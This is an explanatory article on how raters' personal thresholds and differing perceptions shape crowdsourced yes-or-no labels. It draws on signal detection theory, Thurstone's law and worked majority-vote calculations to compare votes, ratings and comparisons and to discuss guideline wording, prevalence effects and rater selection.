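# Personal thresholds and ambiguous perception in crowdsourced yes-or-no labels, and how to choose a labelling scheme

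## What a rater does when asked for a yes or no

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people, called raters, to judge items such as comments, images or search results. Raters are usually strangers working through an online marketplace, and they often answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is toxic or a scan shows disease. Several raters judge each item, and a researcher combines their answers into one label. Raters often disagree, most of all about a subjective construct, which is a property whose strength in an item depends on how people understand it. Toxicity is the usual example. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make people leave a discussion, and notes that agreement among raters of such comments has historically been poor.

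Two raters, Ana and Ben, read a reply under a news story: "Did you even read the damn article, or just the headline as usual?" Ana labels it toxic and Ben does not. Perhaps Ana hears contempt in "as usual" where Ben hears a joke between two people who argue every week. If so, they may well agree on how rude a comment has to be to count as toxic, and differ only on how rude this one is. Or perhaps both find it moderately rude, but Ben considers that normal for an online argument and Ana does not. The researcher records the same two labels in both cases, one yes and one no.

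The difference matters if the researcher instead asks which of two comments is ruder. Ben's tolerance for rudeness then no longer affects his answer, but whether he notices the joke still does.

### From features to an answer

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, wrote down a simple model that keeps the two explanations apart. It begins with the item. Describe everything observable about the comment as a long list of numbers X₁, X₂ and so on: how many swear words it contains, how many digs at the person addressed, what the poster's profile picture shows. Each rater attaches a weight ωₖ to each feature, and the weights are that rater's private understanding of what toxicity is. The weighted sum is the perceived strength, which is how strongly this rater senses the construct in this item:

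θ = X₁ω₁ + X₂ω₂ + … = Σₖ Xₖωₖ

The rater then compares θ with a personal threshold and answers yes if θ is above it. The comparison need not be conscious.

Suppose that only swear words and digs matter, and that the reply above contains one swear word and two digs. By convention, the squares of a rater's weights add up to 1. If Ana's weights are 0.6 for swearing and 0.8 for digs, she perceives a strength of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Ben cares mostly about swearing, with weights of 0.96 and 0.28, so he perceives 0.96 + 0.56 = 1.52. If both have a threshold of 1.8, Ana says yes and Ben says no. If Ben instead had Ana's weights and a threshold of 2.5, he would perceive 2.2, as she does, but would still say no.

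The model adds features together, but it can also account for how they combine. A swear word aimed at a person is ruder than the same word aimed at the weather, so the researcher can list that combination as a separate feature. It is harder to separate perception from judgement. If one rater perceives every comment as half a point ruder than Ana does but shares her threshold, and another perceives what Ana perceives but has a threshold half a point lower, the two will give the same yes-or-no answer to every comment. No number of votes could tell them apart. In practice, then, "threshold" has to cover any leniency or severity that a rater shows consistently across items, and "perception" covers what is particular to one rater's reading of one item. Narimanzadeh and colleagues make this division in their simulation based on the model, which gives each rater a single threshold and a separate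 perceived strength for every item.

### Votes, ratings and comparisons

A labelling scheme is the kind of answer a researcher asks for. A vote is a yes or no about one item. A rating places one item on a scale, say from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the rater says which of two items has more of the construct, and is sometimes allowed to answer "equal".

Asking for ratings instead of a yes or no increases the number of personal thresholds. In the standard treatment, which Ashby and Wenger (2023) set out in *Statistical Decision Theory*, a person using a scale with r points needs r − 1 boundaries to divide it. Ana's 3 and Ben's 4 can therefore reflect the same perception, just as her yes and his no can. A five-point scale requires each rater to set four boundaries instead of one, but it also records more about where the item lies.

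Ana doesn't need such a line to compare two comments. Her answer depends on the difference between their perceived strengths, so a general severity that adds half a point to both has no effect. Other biases can remain. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that people in experiments who choose between two stimuli often favour one position, such as whichever stimulus comes second, even though psychologists like to describe these choices as free of bias because "yes" is not a possible answer.

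Three quantities describe how much a population of raters varies in this model.

Perception ambiguity (σ_p) is the standard deviation of perceived strength across raters for the same item. The item's true strength (μ) is the mean of those perceptions. Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat this mean as the true value because they see no better authority on a subjective construct than the population itself. They also assume that the perceptions follow a bell curve, reasoning that a sum of many separately weighted features tends towards one.

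Threshold diversity (σ_t) is the standard deviation of personal thresholds across raters.

Comparison ambiguity is the smallest difference in perceived strength at which a rater can order two items. If it is 0.5, Ana can order two comments she perceives at 2.2 and 1.5, but not two she perceives at 2.2 and 2.0.

| Source of disagreement | Vote | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception ambiguity | Affects it | Affects it | Affects it |
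| Threshold diversity | Affects it | Affects it, at every boundary on the scale | No effect |
| Comparison ambiguity | No effect | No effect | Affects it |

No scheme escapes perception ambiguity. If Ana and Ben read the same reply differently, they will do so whatever the form of the question.

Disagreement in real data usually comes from a mix of these sources. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters decided whether items showed stigma, and a newcomer joined two experienced raters for the third round. The newcomer said yes to 66.7% of the items, and the other two said yes to 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's lower personal threshold probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. If the three had perceived every item alike and differed only in their thresholds, the other two would have said yes to every item the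 strictest rater said yes to. All three would have agreed on 58% of the items and split on the 42% that fell between the strictest and most lenient thresholds. They actually agreed on 39%. The rest of the gap must come from different readings of the same items, or from careless answers, which the three quantities leave out.

An aggregation method is a rule for turning many raters' answers into one label or score. The most common rule for yes-or-no answers is the majority vote, which gives each item the label that more than half of its raters chose. Three raters per item is typical. The vote share, which is the fraction of raters who answered yes, keeps more of the information. If two of three raters answer yes, the share is two thirds. Zhang and colleagues suggest reading this fraction as the likelihood that a comment is toxic, since there may be no single correct answer. That is reasonable,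 but a share of two thirds doesn't show whether the rater who answered no saw less toxicity in the comment or needed more of it to answer yes.

Researchers can also require more or less than half of the raters to say yes. *VABench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle objects in space, used three raters per judgment and recomputed its results under a strict rule, where all three had to say yes, and a permissive rule, where one yes was enough. The averages over its nine criteria were stable, but according to the paper, this does not guarantee that each separate score or the ranking of systems is stable.

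### Features that ought not to count

So far, disagreement has meant scatter around the right value, but the crowd's average can also be wrong. Suppose the researcher wants labels that ignore the poster's race, but many raters give some weight to a racial feature in the profile picture. If those weights average out to zero across the population, with some raters harsher on such posters and others milder, perception ambiguity rises for those comments and μ doesn't change. If the average weight is 0.3, μ is 0.3 too high for every comment posted under such a picture. Narimanzadeh and colleagues treat this as bias, as distinct from random error, and point to existing toxicity labels, which correlate with the mere presence of terms related to race or to LGBTQ people.

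Hiring more raters does not help here. It brings the estimate closer to μ, and μ is the wrong number. Switching to comparisons doesn't remove the problem either, because the unwanted feature sits inside the perceived strength, before any threshold comes into play. It cancels only where both items in the pair have the feature. (Whether votes make the bias worse than comparisons do is a separate matter.)

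Even when the weights average out to zero, the mean may describe a reading that hardly anyone has. This can happen if half the raters add half a point for a feature and the other half subtract it. Narimanzadeh and colleagues state that their approach assumes a population with a single peak and a meaningful average, which is a strong assumption for a construct on which people divide into camps.

### Where the model comes from

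Narimanzadeh and colleagues describe their model in terms of survey research, but its parts are much older than crowdsourcing. The step from a perceived strength to a yes or a no is the central idea of signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s while working on problems such as reading radar and sonar. *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, a progress report by Swets, Branneman and colleagues at MIT, describes it as a theory modelled on statistical decision theory that fitted how people detected simple sounds and lights. The group was trying to extend it to less restricted situations.

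Landy gives the example of a foggy street at night, where you hear something like footsteps and half see a shape. The theory treats all of this as a single quantity of evidence, which varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts do not. You say that someone is there if the evidence exceeds your criterion, the amount of evidence you require. Your answers also depend, separately, on your sensitivity, or discriminability, which is how much the evidence typically differs between when someone is there and when no one is. For items with a known right answer, a researcher can estimate both sensitivity and criterion from how often a person says yes correctly and how often mistakenly.

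The criterion is a personal threshold. In the older theory, people choose it and adjust it to the stakes. Missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless suitcase, so it makes sense for airport screeners to say yes on weak evidence. Ana may have a low threshold because she thinks leaving abuse in place is worse than removing a joke. That isn't a failure to perceive the comment correctly, and it need not be a mistake. Ashby and Wenger report that in thousands of applications, sensitivity and the criterion have varied separately, much as the theory predicts. A stronger signal mostly changes sensitivity, and different rewards or penalties mostly change the criterion.

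Narimanzadeh and colleagues say the personal threshold expresses a rater's "sensitivity" to the construct, but in signal detection theory "sensitivity" means how well a rater can distinguish items that have the construct from items that don't.

The support from those thousands of applications also carries over less directly to toxic comments. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows whether there was a signal, and the noise is mostly variation within one person from trial to trial. With toxic comments, there is no such fact to check, and the variation of interest is between people. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the laboratory case. It describes work at Facebook that applies signal detection theory to people who decide whether posts break a written policy on bullying, and for a subset of posts it treats a policy expert's judgment as the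 truth. This is plausible because the expert can judge posts against the written policy. It would be harder to find an expert whose judgment of what people find rude could be treated the same way.

The treatment of comparisons goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument registers, such as the excellence of handwriting, from judgments about pairs. Thurstone's starting point was that people looking twice at the same pair do not always give the same answer, so what they perceive must fluctuate. The standard deviation of those fluctuations for one specimen, which he called its discriminal dispersion, is large for an ambiguous specimen and small for a clear one. Perception ambiguity is the same idea, moved from one observer on many occasions to many observers on one. His law connects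 the distance between two specimens with the proportion of judgments favouring one of them:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and x₁₂ is the point on a standard bell curve that has the observed proportion below it. In the simplest version, the dispersions are equal and the correlation r is zero, so the distance between the specimens is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of the dispersion. If 76% of judgments favour the first specimen, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the specimens are one unit apart.

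In Thurstone's 1927 formula, r is the correlation between a judge's deviations on the two specimens. He explains it with a judge in a generous mood, who perceives more excellence than usual in both. The two deviations rise together, so r is high and the spread of the difference shrinks, because the rater's general severity again cancels out of the comparison.

Thurstone thought the law could safely be extended from one observer to a group unless prejudices "for or against particular elements of the specimen" split the group, which is the problem of the excluded feature and the divided population. He also assumed that people can order any two specimens they perceive as different, but conceded that this probably fails for very small differences. Comparison ambiguity measures that failure.

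In the simulation by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, a rater who sees the same item again perceives exactly the same strength. Thurstone's older model is better on this point, because it is based on the fact that a person's perception of an item varies from one viewing to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends showing raters some items twice, and counts any change in a yes-or-no style choice as an inconsistency. This disagreement between a rater's own answers is neither a difference in threshold nor a settled difference in reading, and a researcher who asks each rater about each item only once can't detect it.

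### Labels in training and checking AI systems

Developers use raters' yes-or-no answers to train AI systems, among other things. In Bakalar and colleagues' bullying example, a rater's yes can get a post removed at once. It also becomes training data for a classifier that then classifies other posts on its own, so the classifier can learn the crowd's habits of judgment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's ratings of the models' answers and on people's choices between answers.

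Developers also use people's answers to check trained systems. *AVCORP* (2026) combines two labelling schemes. Its raters choose the better of two recorded traces and also pass or fail each trace on four criteria, and the researchers compare the results with an automated judge's verdicts. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), six raters labelled the thoughts and actions of AI agents, including whether an action was safe. The researchers dropped eight of 251 sampled items, four because the scenario was ambiguous and four because more than one label was defensible. Careful people can interpret such items differently, so removing them makes the benchmark cleaner but probably also a little easier than the real situations it represents.

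What researchers can later learn about raters depends on which records they keep. *VABench* is based on 87,696 yes-or-no judgments but kept only the tallies for each item, with no record of who gave which answer. It acknowledges that it therefore cannot report how far any individual rater leaned towards yes.

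## Deciding what the label should mean and wording the question

Before collecting labels, a researcher has to decide whether differences between raters are mistakes. Ana labelled the comment "Did you even read the damn article, or just the headline as usual?" yes, and Ben labelled it no. Whether either of them was wrong depends on what the label is supposed to record.

The label could record the population's average perception, the true strength μ. Narimanzadeh and colleagues choose this target and compare it to how American courts define obscenity. Since *Roth v. United States* in 1957, the Supreme Court has asked how an "average person" applying community standards would judge the material. The label could instead record the share of people who would say yes, or whether the comment breaks a written rule.

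The same reply can have different correct labels under these targets. Suppose people perceive it at 2.0 on average and the researcher has set the cut-off at 1.8, so it is toxic by average perception. Suppose personal thresholds average 2.3, with σ_p = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8. A rater says yes if perceived strength exceeds their threshold. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, perceived strength minus threshold averages −0.3 with a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, so 38% of people would say yes. The reply is acceptable under a rule against swearing at other users, because "damn" is aimed at the article, but it violates a rule against all swearing even if nobody minds it.

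| Target | Label for the reply | Differences in perception | Differences in thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perception | Yes | Scatter around the target | Error |
| Share who would say yes | 38% | Part of the answer | Part of the answer |
| Rule against swearing at users | No | Error | Error |

A researcher who wants to measure average perception should therefore try to remove the effect of personal thresholds, while one who wants to know how many people would object should keep it.

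### One standard or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own views, while prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one view set out in the researcher's guidelines.

The case for inviting raters' own views is that a low threshold may reflect something the majority doesn't know. If 30% of people find a comment hateful, and they are mostly the people it is about, a majority vote labels it not hateful and their objection is lost. Keeping each rater's answer can also help train AI systems. Röttger and colleagues cite work on abuse detection in which models trained on several raters' separate answers outperformed models trained on one combined label, even at predicting the combined label.

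Doing this properly is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on an item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds. One toxicity dataset they describe used 641 raters but covered only 15 examples. And if there is no right answer, low agreement may reflect either sincere differences or careless work.

A single standard makes more sense for a company enforcing a content policy, since whether a user's comment stays up should not depend on which rater saw it. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the researcher can fix either problem. People can also read a written rule and object to it. But Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice of rule may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it.

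They consider neither approach better in general, but they criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two. The majority opinion among a few strangers can give a rough idea of what most people would say, but a company can't learn from it how its policy applies.

### Opinions, criteria and violations

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by randomly dividing 60 raters into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The third answered the second group's question but received only a short definition.

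| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement of 73.9% with a kappa of 0.20 implies that one of the two answers made up about four in five responses. Raters answering at random in those proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time, so 73.9% is worse than it sounds. The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the word "criteria" and a short definition had no detectable effect in the experiment.

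A question can also move everyone's threshold in the same direction, which measures of agreement may not reveal. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features. A dog, for example, broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 raters judged each item under each condition.

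In the factual condition, raters said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a rater said yes to any of the three. In the normative condition, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Raters found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The proportion of items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals.

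Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If a rater wrongly says yes to each feature 10% of the time, 27% of harmless items will get at least one yes. But this can't explain the whole gap, because raters in the factual condition also said yes more often to 11 of the 12 features taken separately. Missing context doesn't fully explain it either. Balagopalan and colleagues told another group what the judgment was about, for instance whether a dog would suit a small indoor space, and that group's answers still differed from the normative ones.

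They interpret this as people giving the benefit of the doubt when a yes amounts to an accusation. In the threshold model, the normative question raises the average threshold, and hiring more raters would not undo that.

AI models trained on factual labels also wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on normative ones. The loss of accuracy was comparable to adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the data. So if a yes will lead to a comment's removal, the researcher should ask raters whether the comment breaks the rule. If the aim is to measure how rude people find the comment, the question should not mention a penalty, because that will make raters more reluctant to say yes.

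The choice of word also matters, though it probably affects what people look for more than where they draw the line. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked people how they decide whether a comment is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". About 10% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, but none of those asked about "hateful" did. In the main survey, 30% of raters would not have removed any comment from a platform, including some who had rated a comment "extremely toxic".

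### What guidelines and examples can fix

An example item can show raters where to set their thresholds. Suppose the researcher tells Ana and Ben that the reply about the headline is just barely toxic. Ana perceives its toxicity as 2.2 and Ben as 1.52, so each adopts their own value as a threshold. They now agree about this reply and any other reply with one swear word and two digs.

They can still disagree about a comment with two swear words and one dig. Ana weights swearing at 0.6 and digs at 0.8, so she perceives a strength of 2.0 and says no. Ben weights them at 0.96 and 0.28, so he perceives 2.2 and says yes. The example set their thresholds but did not change their weights. To bring their answers closer, the researcher would need examples with different mixtures of features, or an instruction about how much digs should count.

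Such instructions have limits. Narimanzadeh and colleagues point out that a comment has too many features for any guideline to cover them all, and that people may hold biases too deeply to drop them on request. Röttger and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts about dialect and race reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. Their own experiment shows that detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement, but it does not separate the effect of shared thresholds from the effect of a shared reading of the posts.

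Asking raters which guideline they applied can help show why they disagree. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters usually don't record this, so the link between rule and label is lost. If Ana and Ben both cite the rule on insults but give different answers, the researcher can clarify what counts as an insult. If only Ana cites it, Ben may not have noticed the insult.

### Thresholds move during the work

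Raters' thresholds shift with how common positive items seem to be, although we have treated them as fixed so far. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a scan. When targets were rare, people's threshold for saying yes was about 1.8 standard deviations stricter than when targets were roughly half the items. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

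This strictness makes some sense. If one scan in ten shows disease, a person who always says no is right 90% of the time. Always saying no is a poor strategy only because missing the disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

For subjective constructs, the shift can go the other way. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people received no feedback. People called more of the purplish dots blue as blue dots became rarer, and judged more of the ambiguous research proposals unethical as unethical ones became rarer. Toxicity raters usually work without feedback too, so they might become harsher as toxic comments become rarer. But this effect is less consistent than the shift towards strictness. In Lyu and colleagues' own experiment, novices and medical professionals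 looked for blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Both groups became stricter as blasts became rarer if they received feedback, but neither changed reliably without it.

Earlier items can also affect later judgments. Some novices first completed a block with feedback, and blasts were rare by the end of it. They stayed strict in the next block, even though half the images were blasts again and there was no feedback. Their criterion in that second block averaged 0.89, where zero means no leaning towards yes or no. Novices who started without feedback averaged 0.04. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same carry-over among online volunteers judging skin lesions.

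If a researcher sends out all the mild comments on Monday and the vicious ones on Tuesday, part of the difference between the two days' labels may come from the order. Shuffling the comments prevents this. Repeating a few of them in every batch would show whether labellers' thresholds are drifting.

### An experiment on rare cases

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined what happens when researchers combine answers from raters whose thresholds have all shifted the same way. They began with data from an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts and non-blasts. For 39 students, blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the images, depending on the block. Another 57 students saw 50% blasts first, then either 10% or 90%. The students knew the proportion before each block and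 received no feedback after practice.

The rarer blasts were, the more of them students missed and the fewer false alarms they raised. At 10%, they missed 51.1% on average.

Epping and colleagues then drew seven answers at random for each image, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. In most conditions the majority made fewer errors than the average student. But when only 10% of images were blasts, it missed more of them, and misses increased as the number of votes rose from one to three, five and seven. False alarms followed the same pattern when 90% of images were blasts. This happens because voting makes the more likely answer even more likely. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of missing a blast, a majority of seven misses it 12.6% of the time. If the chance is 51.1%, the majority misses it 52.4% of the time. By this calculation the six extra votes do little harm in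 the second case, but they don't protect against misses.

To test remedies, the researchers ran a field experiment with 290 raters on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images each rater saw came from a separate set with known answers, and raters received feedback on those. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these feedback images. Raters answered yes or no, or gave a probability. The researchers combined nine answers per image.

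With 20% blasts in the feedback, individual raters missed roughly 35–40% of blasts, and the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28%. Raising the proportion to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. Asking for probabilities barely changed the individual miss rate, but the averaged probabilities missed far fewer blasts than the combined yes-or-no answers. An answer of 45% pulls the average up, but would count as a no in a vote.

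The last remedy was recalibration, which uses the images with known answers to correct the probabilities:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original probability and f is the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability, and α spreads them out or pulls them closer together. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, 35% becomes 59%, which changes the answer from no to yes.

When blasts were rare in the feedback, correcting each rater separately raised individual misses to about 60%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each rater had seen too few known images for a stable correction. When they also recalibrated the averages of nine answers, misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. They did not try this second correction on its own, so it is unclear whether the first helped.

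Image classifiers trained on the labels mostly had the same pattern of errors as the labels. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did. In that condition, classifiers trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts.

Balanced feedback and recalibration both require items with known answers. Experts can supply those answers if a written rule defines the label. If the label instead means average perception, the researcher would first have to ask a large sample of the population about some of the items.

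### Who does the rating

Thresholds and readings also vary with people's backgrounds and experiences. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments, with five people rating each comment. The sample deliberately included many borderline comments, and raters gave differing ratings on 85% of them. With other characteristics held constant, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. The odds were 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed toxic content as for those who had not. Men and women did not differ significantly.

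An odds ratio of 1.64 is a noticeable but not enormous difference. If other raters call 30% of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ raters would call about 41% toxic. A pool that is 16% LGBTQ+, like Kumar and colleagues' sample, would then call about 32% of comments toxic, and a pool that is half LGBTQ+ would call about 36% toxic.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found much smaller overall differences. They recruited African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group of raters who were neither, and collected five ratings per comment from each group on the same 25,500 comments. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ group, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American group. The differences may have been small because all the raters had passed a screening test that explained the correct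 answer after each mistake, which could have brought their thresholds closer together.

Groups with the same average can still disagree about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, each specialised group's average differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. It seems more likely that the groups read these comments differently than that one was generally more severe. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched. But some of the disagreement must be chance, because each average came from only five people, and Goyal and colleagues did not compare two control groups to see how much disagreement chance alone would produce.

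A person's demographic group is also a fairly weak guide to their threshold. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the cut-off of Perspective, a toxicity classifier. Compared with a single cut-off for everyone, personal cut-offs raised accuracy by 86%, while cut-offs for each demographic group raised it by at most 20.6%. The 86% overstates the benefit because the single cut-off was a poor baseline. Only 35% of the comments it flagged were ones people wanted to avoid, so flagging nothing would have been more accurate. Each personal cut-off was also based on just 20 ratings and probably fitted some noise. Still, the results suggest that thresholds differ a good deal within a group.

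If the label is meant to measure average perception or the share of people who would say yes, the researcher should first decide whose views it represents and recruit raters from that population. Matching the population's demographics helps, but a few raters per item can't represent the variety within each group. If the budget is limited, it makes sense to spend more of it on comments about particular groups and to include members of those groups among the raters. With a written rule, it matters less who applies it, but Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse pool even then, because guidelines have gaps and raters fill them with their own judgment.

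## How thresholds and ambiguity change a majority vote

Suppose the researcher chooses average perception as the target, so the right label is yes for every comment whose true strength μ is above the cut-off. The researcher labels each comment by the majority of three votes. How often the majority is right depends on how far μ is from the raters' average threshold, and on how much perceptions and thresholds vary.

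### From one vote to three

Write m for the average threshold. If perceived strength and threshold vary independently and follow bell curves, their difference has mean μ − m and standard deviation √(σ_p² + σ_t²), as in the earlier example of the reply. The chance that a randomly drawn rater says yes is therefore:

p = Φ((μ − m) / √(σ_p² + σ_t²))

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below x. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ(0) = 0.5. About 84% lies below 1 and 16% below −1. The formula divides the comment's distance from the average threshold by the total spread, then applies Φ to the result.

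If three independent raters each say yes with probability p, all three say yes with probability p³. Exactly two say yes with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three can be the one who says no. The chance of a yes majority is the sum of these, 3p² − 2p³.

Take a comment 0.5 above the cut-off, and suppose the average threshold is exactly at the cut-off.

| σ_p | σ_t | Total spread | One rater says yes | Majority of three says yes |
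|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 76% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 67% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 67% | 75% |

Doubling threshold diversity raises the error rate of a three-rater majority vote from about 14% to 25%. With seven raters, the error rate would fall to about 6% in the first row and 16% in the second. Comments close to the cut-off are much harder to label. With the spreads in the first row, a majority vote of three raters mislabels a comment only 0.1 above the cut-off 42% of the time.

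The last two rows are identical because the formula contains only the sum σ_p² + σ_t². For a single comment and freshly drawn raters, variation in how people read the comment has the same effect on the vote as variation in their thresholds.

A change in the spread can also be mistaken for a change in the average threshold. Suppose a comment is 0.5 below the average threshold. With a total spread of 0.71, 24% of raters say yes. If perception ambiguity then rises from 0.5 to 1, 33% say yes, because more people perceive the comment as strong. Lowering everyone's threshold by 0.18 instead would also raise the share to 33%.

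*Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (Lee, Denison and Ma, 2023) re-examines a laboratory experiment that raises the same problem. People were more willing to report a faint pattern in a part of the screen they were not attending to, although they were no better at detecting it there. The original explanation was that people kept one fixed threshold and inattention made their perceptions noisier, so more of those perceptions crossed it. The paper shows that the answers also fit a threshold that moves with attention. The rates of yes answers could not show which explanation was right, because nobody had measured the noise independently.

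### When the same three raters label everything

Thresholds and ambiguity are no longer interchangeable when the same people label many items, because in this model a rater's threshold stays the same while their reading varies from comment to comment.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater perceive every comment the same way and have thresholds of 1.8, 2.5 and 2.1. A comment perceived at 2.0 gets one yes, and a comment perceived at 2.2 gets two. The majority therefore says yes to everything above 2.1, as the third rater would alone. In general, the majority's cut-off is the median of the three thresholds, however many comments they label.

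The standard deviation of the median of three random thresholds is about 0.67 times that of a single threshold. With σ_t = 0.5, the median is therefore typically about 0.33 away from the intended cut-off. If true strengths follow a standard bell curve centred on the intended cut-off, a shift of that size gives about 13% of items the wrong label, because they lie between the two cut-offs. Some trios have a median closer to the intended cut-off, so the average share of wrong labels over all possible trios is about 10%.

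That average is no worse than the average from drawing three new raters for every item. But the errors are distributed differently, as the table shows for a spread of 0.5 from one source and none from the other.

| Raters | Source of disagreement | Items mislabelled on average | Errors in one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| New for each item | Either | 10% | On both sides of the cut-off |
| Same three | Perception ambiguity | 10% | On both sides of the cut-off |
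| Same three | Threshold diversity | 10% | All on one side |

If the researcher wants to know what proportion of comments are toxic, errors on both sides largely cancel, but a fixed trio's errors do not. If the trio's median threshold is 0.33 too high, it labels 37% of the comments toxic instead of 50%. Its labels still split the comments cleanly by strength, though, so moving the cut-off once would correct all of them. The researcher would need to know how far to move it, and models that estimate each rater's threshold are meant to provide that information.

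Fixed panels are common in research. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, if the raters had differed only in their thresholds, a majority vote would have labelled 30.0% of the third-round items as stigma, the same share as the middle rater. Replacing the strictest rater with another person as lenient as the newcomer would have raised that to 66.7%. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion rather than by vote, and revised their guidelines as they went.

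Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *Scaling and Disagreements*, used a collection of 964 Arabic tweets in which a liberal, a moderate and a conservative rater each judged every tweet for misogyny. Choosing raters this way ensures that the data include different views. But if the three differed only in their thresholds, and the moderate's was in the middle, the majority label would match the moderate's label for every tweet.

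### When the whole pool is strict or lenient

Drawing new raters for each item doesn't help if the pool's average threshold is in the wrong place. The reply under the news story lies above the researcher's cut-off, but only 38% of people would call it toxic. The majority vote is yes 33% of the time with three raters, 26% with seven, and less than 1% with 101. Adding raters makes the vote more likely to match the pool's verdict, which is wrong here if the label is meant to record average perception.

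This affects every comment whose true strength lies between the cut-off and the average threshold. The same thing happened to the rare blasts in the experiment by Epping and colleagues.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a majority vote is sure to reach the right answer as the number of raters grows. In effect, the raters' average accuracy on the item must stay above one half. For example, if good raters are right 80% of the time and all the others are always wrong, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be good. A crowd can easily meet this condition over a whole dataset and still fail it for the items just above the cut-off.

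### What the vote share keeps

Disagreement among raters is a problem for a researcher who wants one correct label, but it also helps show how toxic a comment is. When raters have different thresholds, a vicious comment gets more yes votes than a barely toxic one. Both would get a unanimous yes if all raters perceived every comment alike and shared one threshold.

Suppose true strengths follow a standard bell curve, and three raters who perceive them exactly have thresholds of −0.67, 0 and 0.67. These thresholds divide the curve into quarters, so the number of yes votes, from zero to three, shows which quarter a comment belongs to. A majority vote shows only whether the comment is in the lower two quarters or the upper two, which is the same as the middle rater's answer.

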